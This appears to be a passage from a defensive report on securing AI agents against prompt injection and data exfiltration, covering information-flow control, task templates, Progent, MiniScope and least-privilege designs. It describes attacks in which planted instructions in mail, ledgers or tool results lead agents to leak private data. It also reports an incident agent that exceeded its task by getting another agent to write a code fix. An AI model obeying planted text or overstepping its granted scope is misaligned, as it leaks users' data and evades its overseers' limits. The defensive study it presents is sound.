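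The assistant reads the thread, the customer's message and the proposed code. It follows the hidden instruction and quotes the developers in its comment, so anyone on the internet can read about the customer and the flaw.

The assistant didn't send mail, edit a post or change any code. The writing program accepted the comment because an employee had linked to the pull request. Checking the developer's permissions wouldn't have helped, because the developer is allowed to read the two private sources and to comment in public. The session had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, although no single system supplied more than two of them.

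The table shows the private text the assistant can read and the two ways that text can reach people outside the firm.

| Private source | Comment on a public pull request | Draft reply to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Support mail | Open | Open, if an employee sends the draft |
| Staff threads | Open | Open, if an employee sends the draft |
| Private code | Closed, because each session covers one repository | Open, if an employee sends the draft |

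Five paths are open. An employee has to act before a draft reaches a customer, but nobody checks the public comments.

Private code can still reach a public pull request over two sessions. Suppose a developer asks in a chat thread how the product checks passwords, and the assistant quotes private code in its reply. An hour later, a colleague links to a public pull request in the same thread and asks the assistant to comment on it. The new session can't open the private repository, but it reads the thread, which now contains the code.

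| Cut | Open paths removed | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| No reading of support mail | 2 | Most of the assistant's job |
| No reading of staff threads | 2 | Answers to follow-up questions |
| No reading of private code | 1 | Reviews and fixes for the product |
| No draft replies | 3 | Faster answers to customers |
| No comments on public pull requests | 2 | Reviews of outsiders' code |
| No public comments after reading private text | 2 | Only the public comments that follow a private read |

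With m private sources and n ways to send data out, there are up to m × n paths. Giving the assistant read-only access to the firm's staff calendar would add two more paths.

Blocking public comments only after a session has read private data closes the same two paths as banning them altogether, and still lets the assistant review outsiders' code. To apply this rule, the harness has to track what each session has read.

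### Archestra's bug-fixing bot

Archestra, which makes a platform for AI agents, uses a rule like this for its own bot, which Orlando (2026) describes in *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🦀 in Slack*. An employee posts a bug report in Slack with a crab emoji. About three minutes later, a new virtual machine is running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads the thread and starts on a fix. In Orlando's example, a colleague, Mark, wanted to keep typing while the product's chat window compressed a long conversation. The bot wrote the fix, had several models review it and posted a video of the result.

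Some jobs require the bot to read more than code. To find out why a test system is slow, for example, it can read Archestra's staging servers, Slack, call recordings and product analytics. These tools are all read-only and use the permissions of the person who asked. But the bot also has web access and pushes code to GitHub, where Archestra's main repository is public. Orlando calls this combination the lethal trifecta, which Archestra "wired up on purpose". The bot's instructions tell it never to name a customer, but Orlando doesn't consider that a real control.

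OpenAPPA is a program that checks each of the bot's tool calls before it runs. A session starts without restrictions. Once the bot reads from an internal tool, OpenAPPA marks the session as internal and blocks posts to public destinations unless an authorised reviewer allows them. The bot can still investigate a bug, but it needs approval to copy an internal log into a public GitHub issue.

Commands are harder to track than tools because a coding agent can read a server in many ways. Archestra wrote a script that checks which servers a command reads from. If the script doesn't recognise a command, a language model classifies it and can make mistakes.

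Each session begins with a Slack thread, so the restriction should apply almost from the start. The bot opens its pull requests in a private copy of the repository, and someone has to write "Promote" before the code becomes public. Mark watched the video and wrote "Ship it", then "Promote". OpenAPPA is still a preview, and Orlando doesn't report how many leaks it has stopped. The example is therefore better evidence that people can work with such a rule than that the rule catches attacks.

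### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

A rule triggered when an agent reads private data can take effect too late. Suppose the harness gives private mail to the model immediately, but the network filter takes another second to block outside connections. At 10 megabits per second, the agent can send 100,000 characters in 0.08 seconds, enough for the text of dozens of complaints.

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, has published a design that avoids this gap. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, calls the mechanism the Trust Ratchet because it can only reduce what an agent can do during a task. It works as follows:

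1. Before the task, the company decides which reads are protected and which abilities the agent loses after each one.
2. The agent makes a protected read. The harness receives the data but keeps it out of the model's text.
3. A central record moves the task into a restricted state. The record accepts one change at a time, so two simultaneous reads can't undo each other's restrictions.
4. Every program that enforces the limits switches to the new state, clears its saved decisions and confirms the change. The harness finishes or cancels work already under way, and the network filter closes open connections or authorises them again.
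5. After the last confirmation, the harness gives the data to the model. If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the model doesn't get the data.
6. The agent can't regain the lost abilities during the task. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and protected data keeps its restrictions when it enters that task unless someone has authorised their removal.

Withholding the data matters most when an agent does several things at once, because otherwise one part of the task could read the mail while another still had an open internet connection.

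Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. The harness withholds the report until the agent has lost access to the processor and its support desk. A ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the call, and the network filter blocks a direct connection. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format.

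Silverlock presents a reference design without test results. The design can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or through an output format that allows too much. According to Silverlock, coarse rules will probably also block harmless work.

At the invented firm, one harness handles all the assistant's calls. If the harness runs them one at a time, it only needs to turn off public comments before it gives private text to the model. But when someone mentions the assistant in Slack, the harness fetches the thread, so the assistant would be unable to post public comments from the start of every session that began in chat.

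### Reading untrusted text without blocking later work

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *APPA*, the paper behind OpenAPPA. Their software labels each session with who may read its contents and how far the software trusts those contents. When the session takes in new text, the label allows only readers who may see both the old and the new text, and the session's trust level becomes the lower of the two texts' levels. Reading more can never restore an ability the agent has lost, so an agent that opens one web page may be unable to update a database for the rest of the session.

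APPA lets the agent start a temporary child session to read the page. The child inherits the main session's restrictions and can return only values in a form the main session set beforehand, such as a ticket number, a severity and a component from a list. An instruction planted in the page never reaches the main session, though it can still make the child rate a serious bug as minor. Even a number can reveal something private, so an administrator has to decide which answers may lose their restrictions.

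Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs of protected agents using three 2026 models. In simulated office work, the protected agents completed 87% to 91% of tasks. Agents without the restrictions completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Without child sessions, one protected agent completed 56.5% of tasks. On a second benchmark, protected agents completed 64.2% to 76.7%. The developers tested their own system and wrote the office tasks, so the restrictions may reduce task completion more at other companies than these figures suggest.

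### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A more thorough design never lets the same model read untrusted text and choose actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, in which one model has tools and another only reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea. It describes six ways to apply the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

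| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | Lead to a wrong choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
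| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles placeholders for text that only the reading model sees | Change the text behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

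Most of these patterns protect an agent's choice of actions better than the content of those actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to reply to an attacker's email. The plan allows a reply, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant include private information in it, encoded in invisible characters. An employee reviewing the draft would miss it, so the firm's draft program should remove such characters as well as formatting.

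CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, describes the parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the developer's request about the export bug, the program might look like this:

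```
mail = search_mail("export", today)
log = reading_model("Extract the error log", mail)
add_comment(export_pull_request, log)
```

The reading model has no tools. If the customer's message contains an instruction to search for login codes, the instruction can only change the text stored as "log". It can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the message.

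CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before the last line runs, the interpreter compares the people allowed to read "log" with those who can see the pull request. A rule can allow the comment in a private repository whose members may all read support mail, and block it in a public one. This would let the developer's harmless request through, whereas a blanket ban on acting after reading a stranger's message would stop it.

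This works less well when the next step depends on what a message contains. If a support employee writes "deal with this customer's request", the privileged model can't write a useful program without reading the request.

FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, gives the planning model a little more information. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software labels each piece of data for trust and confidentiality and hides untrusted text behind variables. The planning model can ask a reading model a narrow question, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting, and receive only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it.

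Labels also catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers mail. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, asks Alex about them. Only people allowed to read both messages may read a reply based on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco by itself. The same calculation would flag a draft to one of the firm's customers that quoted another customer's complaint.

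### What these designs cost in completed tasks

Researchers tested both designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Costa and colleagues got the results below using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The percentages show how many of the ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

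| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. FIDES completed some of the tasks that the ordinary agent could not complete with the checks on. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

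For the support assistant, the mix of tasks matters as much as the average. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the content of the data in only 5% of office tasks but about 43% of Slack tasks. These designs therefore work better for answering mail and searching a calendar than for open-ended requests in chat.

Accounts of CaMeL agree that it stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks, but disagree about how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says task performance remains comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark and found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* presents a rival system, which completed 59, and had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test. The effect on task performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

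CaMeL lowers task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on professional tasks that several agents carried out together. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which is still a loss that a firm would notice.

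AgentDojo is no longer a useful security test for the best models because they resist its attacks too easily. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their tests for this reason. Attackers who adapt to their target still succeed, so the old attacks' failure doesn't make the separation unnecessary.

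Companies have begun to offer these designs in products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's tool server can now label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding assistant can check these labels, though this feature is experimental.

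Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying access by default, so one forgotten label can leave a path open. GitHub's label for private repositories would also be wrong at the invented firm whenever an employee pasted a customer's message into a private bug report.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let one job read and another write. But GitHub notes that some configurations publish text or merge pull requests automatically, so the separation doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the result.

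### When an agent asks another agent

An agent can also get around its own limits by asking another agent for help. Anthropic built an agent to assist staff during production failures, when someone may have to open a Slack channel and gather the right people. The agent had read-only access to production logs, access to Slack, and the ability to draft the follow-up report in a Google Doc.

Before deployment, Anthropic assessed the agent using its four questions. Anthropic concluded that the agent took in no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack were internal. The agent could write only new documents and Slack messages, and it couldn't edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside addresses. The worst outcome anyone could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted incident channel. Every action would show up in the company's security monitoring within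 minutes.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause in an error trace before the responsible person arrived. In its logged reasoning, it considered its assigned work finished and wondered whether it could fix the problem too. It couldn't change code, so it used Slack to ask another of Anthropic's agents that could, and that agent wrote the fix.

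The second agent could only propose changes. Its fix went into a pull request, which a person reviewed before the code reached production. Staff could also see the request in a Slack channel. Anthropic now considers the worst outcome to be a proposed code change that contains a line from a production log, and it has made such requests a normal part of its incident work.

The original estimate included writing messages in Slack but omitted that a message could get another agent to use its permissions. The list of possible actions was therefore incomplete from the start, although Opus 4 hadn't used this route. Anthropic concludes that companies should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model can't do.

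The most important limit was that the other agent could not merge code. If it had been able to, the same Slack message could have changed production without anyone's approval. The invented firm should list every agent and automated workflow that reacts to posts in the assistant's channels, and include what they can do in its estimate.

An attacker can exploit the same kind of connection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. CaMeL kept both agents to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent planned an extra step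 and sent the email.

To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks on their version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The support assistant has the same weakness when it quotes private code in a thread and a later session reads it, because nothing in the thread marks the code as private.

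Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, instead track information as it passes between agents and block forbidden routes. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded. However, they assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them, and Anthropic's incident agent exceeded its task without an attacker.

### What egress control can and cannot block

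Anthropic's guide calls a list of approved network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. An attacker who takes over the agent still can't send stolen data to a destination that isn't on the list. For this to work, all traffic has to pass through a proxy that the agent's environment can't reconfigure or bypass.

Claude Cowork had such a list, but files still leaked to an attacker's Anthropic account because Anthropic's own address was on it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. Nobody had to approve the upload. The main demonstration used the smaller Claude Haiku, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged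 it without fixing it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic later fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the access token issued for that session. An upload with the attacker's key now fails, even though the address is still on the approved list. Anthropic's argument for egress control holds only if an attacker can't receive data through an approved service.

The support assistant needs Google, Slack and GitHub, where strangers can also open accounts, so the firm's proxy should attach the assistant's own credentials and reject any others. But egress control would still block none of the five paths in the table, because the public comment goes to GitHub and the draft goes to Gmail, both with the correct credentials. Egress control does protect the firm if a flaw in a tool lets the assistant contact some other address.

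### Dividing the support assistant's work

The firm decides that no session should combine private text with public comments. The harness gives each session only the access it needs for the event that started it.

| What starts the session | What the assistant can read | Where it can write |
|---|---|---|
| A new support message | Support mail | One draft reply |
| The weekly schedule | Support mail | The weekly report channel |
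| A mention in a staff channel | The thread, support mail and one private repository, within the requester's permissions | The thread, a draft reply or a private pull request |
| A pull request in a private repository | That repository | That pull request |
| A pull request in a public repository | That repository | That pull request |

A session that reviews public code has no mail or Slack token, so it can't read a customer's message or a staff thread. It therefore can't copy either into a public comment, including any private code in the thread. The firm doesn't need a rule that changes during the session, because the assistant can never both read these messages and post public comments in the same session.

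The three paths through draft replies remain. Beside each draft, the harness lists the threads, code and other customers' messages that the assistant read, so the employee knows what to look for before sending it. The developer who asked about the crash now gets an answer in the private thread and has to copy any useful part to the public pull request.

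## How narrow can access be made for each task?

When a developer mentions the assistant in a staff channel, the session gets the same access to chat, mail and code whatever the request is. But to report how many customers had the export bug this week, the assistant only needs to search the mailbox and post a number. A standing grant that covers every task gives each one more access than it needs.

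The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent's abilities. One skill records its user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. When the user asks for the past week's chart, the skill's instructions also include sending the report to an outside Telegram account and collecting the computer's command history.

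Wu and colleagues found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces (about 10%) led agents to do more than at least one task called for. They rewrote skills so that such actions were available only in tasks that needed them. This cut excess actions by 89%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test.

Ordinary credentials can't limit an agent to the specific action a user requested. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as sending a message, but not its details. If a support employee asks the assistant to report a complaint in one Slack thread, the scope `chat:write` also lets the assistant post the complaint in every other channel where it is a member. Slack can't distinguish the post the employee wanted from the others.

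### Approving a kind of task in advance

Cloudflare's design from August 2026, which includes the Trust Ratchet, also limits what an agent can do when a task begins. Silverlock describes these steps:

1. Someone approves a template for a kind of task, listing what the agent may read, what it may write and for how long.
2. When a task starts, the access program compares the template with the permissions of the agent and of whoever started the task. The task gets only what all of them allow, less anything the owners of the data forbid.
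3. The agent's harness receives a credential for that task, which expires no later than the task ends. The credential works only with a second key that the harness holds, so a thief would need both.
4. The harness writes out each request in full, including its recipient and other details. The access program approves or refuses exactly that text, and the harness sends it unchanged.
5. Later, a review program compares the template with what the agent did and suggests changes to the template's owner.

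The agent can't negotiate its access during a task, so if it needs more, someone has to start a new task. The number of templates depends on how many kinds of work the agent does, not on how often it does them. For example, the support assistant can use one template for all of the approximately 28 replies it drafts each day.

The invented firm could divide its chat sessions like this:

| Template | What the assistant may read | What it may write | Time limit |
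|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about complaints | The thread and support mail | One reply in the thread | 10 minutes |
| Draft a reply to a customer | The thread and that customer's messages | One draft | 10 minutes |
| Explain code | The thread and one private repository | One reply in the thread | 20 minutes |
| Propose a fix | The thread and one private repository | One draft pull request and one reply | 60 minutes |

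GitHub can enforce some of the per-task limits by issuing tokens that last one hour and cover a single repository. The firm's mail and Slack tokens carry the same scopes in every session, so the harness has to enforce the rest.

The developer's request to copy an error log from support mail into a pull request no longer works, because none of the four templates combines mail with a pull request. The firm can add a fifth template, or the developer can copy the log by hand. Blocked requests like this are the main drawback of narrow templates, and the firm will discover most of them only when somebody complains.

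Someone also has to choose the template. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a classifier that identifies the kind of task and is constrained by a fixed limit for the agent's role and a list of forbidden combinations. At the firm, a model could read the developer's request, but not the rest of the thread, and pick one of the four templates. If it picks the wrong one, the assistant gets access that the firm has already approved for another job. For an ambiguous request, such as "Is this the same bug as last week?", the harness could ask the developer to choose.

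### Reviewing permissions that nobody uses

The review program checks whether a template is too wide or too narrow. If many tasks succeed without using a permission, the program suggests removing it. If the harness keeps refusing the same request and the work keeps failing, the program suggests adding a permission. An approved change applies only to later tasks, so an agent can't widen its current permissions by retrying.

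Silverlock warns that both kinds of evidence can mislead. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. If 1% of tasks need a permission, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 tasks will use it (0.99^100). A person who knows why the permission exists should therefore make the decision.

### Letting a model write the rules

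Templates suit work that repeats. For less predictable requests, a model could write a policy for each task, as in the system *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use with them, such as a recipient. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't cover.

In one paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The policy model has received only this request, so it allows one search, for mail from Alice with a particular subject. The email contains a to-do list that includes sending the user a summary of recent mail on Slack. The policy model now proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. After the lookup, it narrows the Slack rule so that the agent can message only that user.

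One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The policy model might fall for it and propose to allow sending mail. To catch this, Progent compares the old policy with the new one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Only 6% of policy updates in the tests were expansions, so a person would not have to approve many.

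Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the author of the policies.

| How Progent handled the policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The model wrote one policy and never changed it | 2.5% |
| The model updated the policy, and software approved every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

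Automatic approval did better than a fixed policy, probably because the narrowing updates, such as the one that restricted the Slack recipient, blocked more attacks than the expansions let through. Refusing every expansion was safer still, but the agent then can't do the tasks on Alice's to-do list.

Progent had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. An older defence, which removes whole tools before a task starts, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more useful work because it ignores the arguments in tool calls. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

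Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, had less room to improve. AgentDojo attacks on it succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The test allowed non-sensitive reading tools in every task, so it provides little evidence about limiting what an agent reads. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not stop the assistant from writing a false summary or copying a customer's details into a reply that the policy permits.

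### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions an agent needs, choosing from the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or can refuse it. MiniScope then checks each call and adds the real credential only if the call is within the approved scopes.

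The calculation is necessary because several scopes can allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, which is the number of calls it allows, and sets x_v to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. Suppose a plan has to read an event and change it. One scope allows 8 reading calls, another allows 10 editing calls, and a third allows 25 calls of both kinds. MiniScope chooses the first two, at a cost of 18.

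Zhu and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to choose the scopes for plans in ten real applications. Commercial models such as GPT 5 chose the best set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so only 20% to 34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much access. The researchers also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail.

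MiniScope made agents 1% to 6% slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The evaluation didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it, so its results can't be compared directly with Progent's.

MiniScope also can't limit access more narrowly than the service's scopes allow. If an employee approves a plan to draft a reply in Gmail, a hidden instruction could make the assistant send the reply, and MiniScope would allow it because one scope covers both drafting and sending. Progent could block the send because its rules name individual tools.

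Which set of permissions is "smallest" also depends on how one counts. MiniScope gives a higher penalty to a scope with five ways to read a calendar than to one whose only call deletes it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. One set of permissions might let an agent read more while another lets it change more. Neither contains the other, so someone has to decide which is worse.

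### Who should write the policy?

People who write policies by hand make mistakes and can't foresee every request. A model can write a policy for each request, but an attacker may influence the model. That risk depends largely on what the model has read before it writes the policy.

A policy based only on the user's request is hard for an outsider to influence. *Beyond OAuth* takes this approach, turning the wording of a request into signed permissions for particular operations. On its developers' own benchmark, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which covers coding agents, a model predicts what the task will need before it sees any repository text or tool results. This prediction limits the main agent and every agent it delegates to.

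However, the request may be vague or contain text from someone else. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request can lead to broader permissions than the user intended. At the invented firm, a support employee might paste a customer's whole message into Slack and write, "@assistant, please sort this out." The policy model would then read the customer's instructions as part of the request.

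Many tasks also can't be planned from the request alone, as Alice's to-do list shows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent may loosen its limits if it updates a policy after reading a malicious tool result. Progent's solver detects every loosening but doesn't distinguish necessary ones from malicious ones. Both kinds come from text the agent has just read, so whoever approves expansions must decide which are necessary.

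Suppose a customer writes, "Please send the corrected invoice to our accountant at this address." The policy model proposes to allow a message to the new address. The solver gives the same answer whether the request is real or an attempt to steal an invoice. An employee could phone the customer to find out. The firm should treat a policy written after the assistant has read outside text as a suggestion, and let it take effect automatically only if it removes access.

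A follow-up request in the same session raises a similar problem. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the harness could erase the agent's working text and write a new policy from scratch. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. They leave open how to change a policy safely while untrusted text remains in the session.

### Charging the agent for extra access

The methods so far decide whether an agent may have a permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026, adds a price. Parkinson and colleagues propose to charge an agent for each minute it holds extra access and to show it the cost, so that it has a reason to choose a weaker tool and give up access it has finished with. Their model has five parts:

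- The baseline is the access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most its owner will let it request.
- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that it can never have, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.
- A lease is a time limit on extra access. In their example, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.
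- The budget pays for the leases and refills over time. If it runs out, the agent loses all its extra access.

Each permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost per minute is the sum of the weights, multiplied by

s = 1/(1 − p),

where p is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already holds, counting the new permission. With one of the Rule of Two's three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request whatever the budget. Properties stay with a session after a lease ends, because the agent may still remember what it read.

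Suppose a developer in a thread asks the support assistant to fix the export bug. The baseline includes reading the thread, which contains staff conversation and a pasted customer message, so the session already holds private data and untrusted input. That makes p = 2/3 and s = 3. The third property is an outside channel. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, only writing to public repositories counts as one, so writing to the private repository does not add this property.

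In a session with untrusted input, reading the repository uses 3 × 1 = 3 units per minute, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. If the fix takes 20 minutes and the assistant requests both permissions at the start, it uses 240 units. If it reads for 18 minutes and requests write access only for the last two, it uses (18 × 3) + (2 × 12) = 78, leaving out the extra units for repeated requests. Without untrusted input, both permissions together would use 1.5 × 4 = 6 units per minute.

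In the example, the assistant has a budget of 600 units, which refills by 5 per minute. It ends with 460 units after the wasteful plan and 586 after the careful one. If a hidden instruction in the customer's message tells it to publish the code in a public repository, the ceiling blocks the request under either plan.

The paper proposes this model and does not test it. Its figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. In one simulated attack, a manipulated agent got read access to eight private repositories before the budget stopped it, though the ceiling kept it from publishing the code. The budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can copy a secret within seconds of getting access. An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget to keep the agent from doing its real work.

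In a companion experiment, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to seeing how powerful each tool is (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They reran the 544 scenarios in which Yang and colleagues had found agents choosing stronger tools than they needed, this time labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the labels, and the agents had no cost budget.

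The labels made seven of the eight models less likely to use a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest drop, from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. But much of the reduction came from models using the stronger tool later rather than avoiding it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got a temporary error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool.

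When the researchers also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry, it tried the first tool again and succeeded. With both labels and instructions, it completed 51.1% of scenarios without a stronger tool, up from 18.8% with neither. A firm can add labels cheaply, but the model still decides which tool to use. The experiment supports using labels in addition to enforced limits, but doesn't show whether a budget would help.

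### Starting broad or starting narrow

A firm must also decide how much access to grant on the first day. In June, Anthropic linked success with Claude Tag to granting generous access at first and cutting it back later. Its July guide favoured least agency, and Anthropic's own default is to enable an agent for a small group first and expand access after watching the results.

The June advice is meant to make the agent useful. Each connected system makes the others more valuable, because the agent can combine a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and a database query in one answer. A team that connects only one system may conclude that the agent isn't much help and never learn what it could do with more access. The July advice is meant to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, including what a later model might do with the same permissions.

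Claude Tag's settings favour standing access. An administrator puts connectors, repositories and instructions for one kind of work into a bundle and applies it to a channel or a whole workspace. A bundle resembles one of Cloudflare's templates, except that its access doesn't end with the task. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a criticism of the broad approach, objecting that each channel's credentials stay live until someone revokes them. Anthropic has said it plans to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access, which would make it less frustrating to start with narrow access.

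Missing permissions are easier to notice than unneeded ones. If the support assistant lacks a permission, a request fails and an employee complains the same day. If it has a permission it doesn't need, nothing goes wrong until an error or an attack uses it, so nobody has a pressing reason to remove it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. This suggests that organisations often don't follow through on plans to reduce access.

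Anthropic's observation about successful teams is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic gives no figures, and the teams with the most work for an agent may simply grant it the most access. A better test would randomly assign similar teams to start with broad or narrow access and follow them for several months. It would compare how many tasks the agent completed, how many legitimate requests it had to refuse, how long people waited for missing permissions and how much access remained unused at the end. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they block.

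Real incidents would probably be too rare to measure in such a trial, so the researchers would have to plant harmless test instructions and record what the agent could reach when it followed them. Starting with broad access would be better if teams that started that way completed far more work and removed unused access within weeks. If the teams that started with narrow access caught up after adding a few permissions, starting broad would have exposed more data for little benefit.

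Until someone runs such a trial, a narrow start suits the invented firm better. It has 50 employees, so the support lead can add a missing permission within a day. The firm begins with the template for questions about complaints, and the harness records every refused request with the reason. In the first month, developers ask the assistant nine times to copy an error log into a pull request. The support lead then adds a template that lets the assistant read one message and write one comment in a private repository.

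## Which actions should wait for a person, and how is damage stopped?

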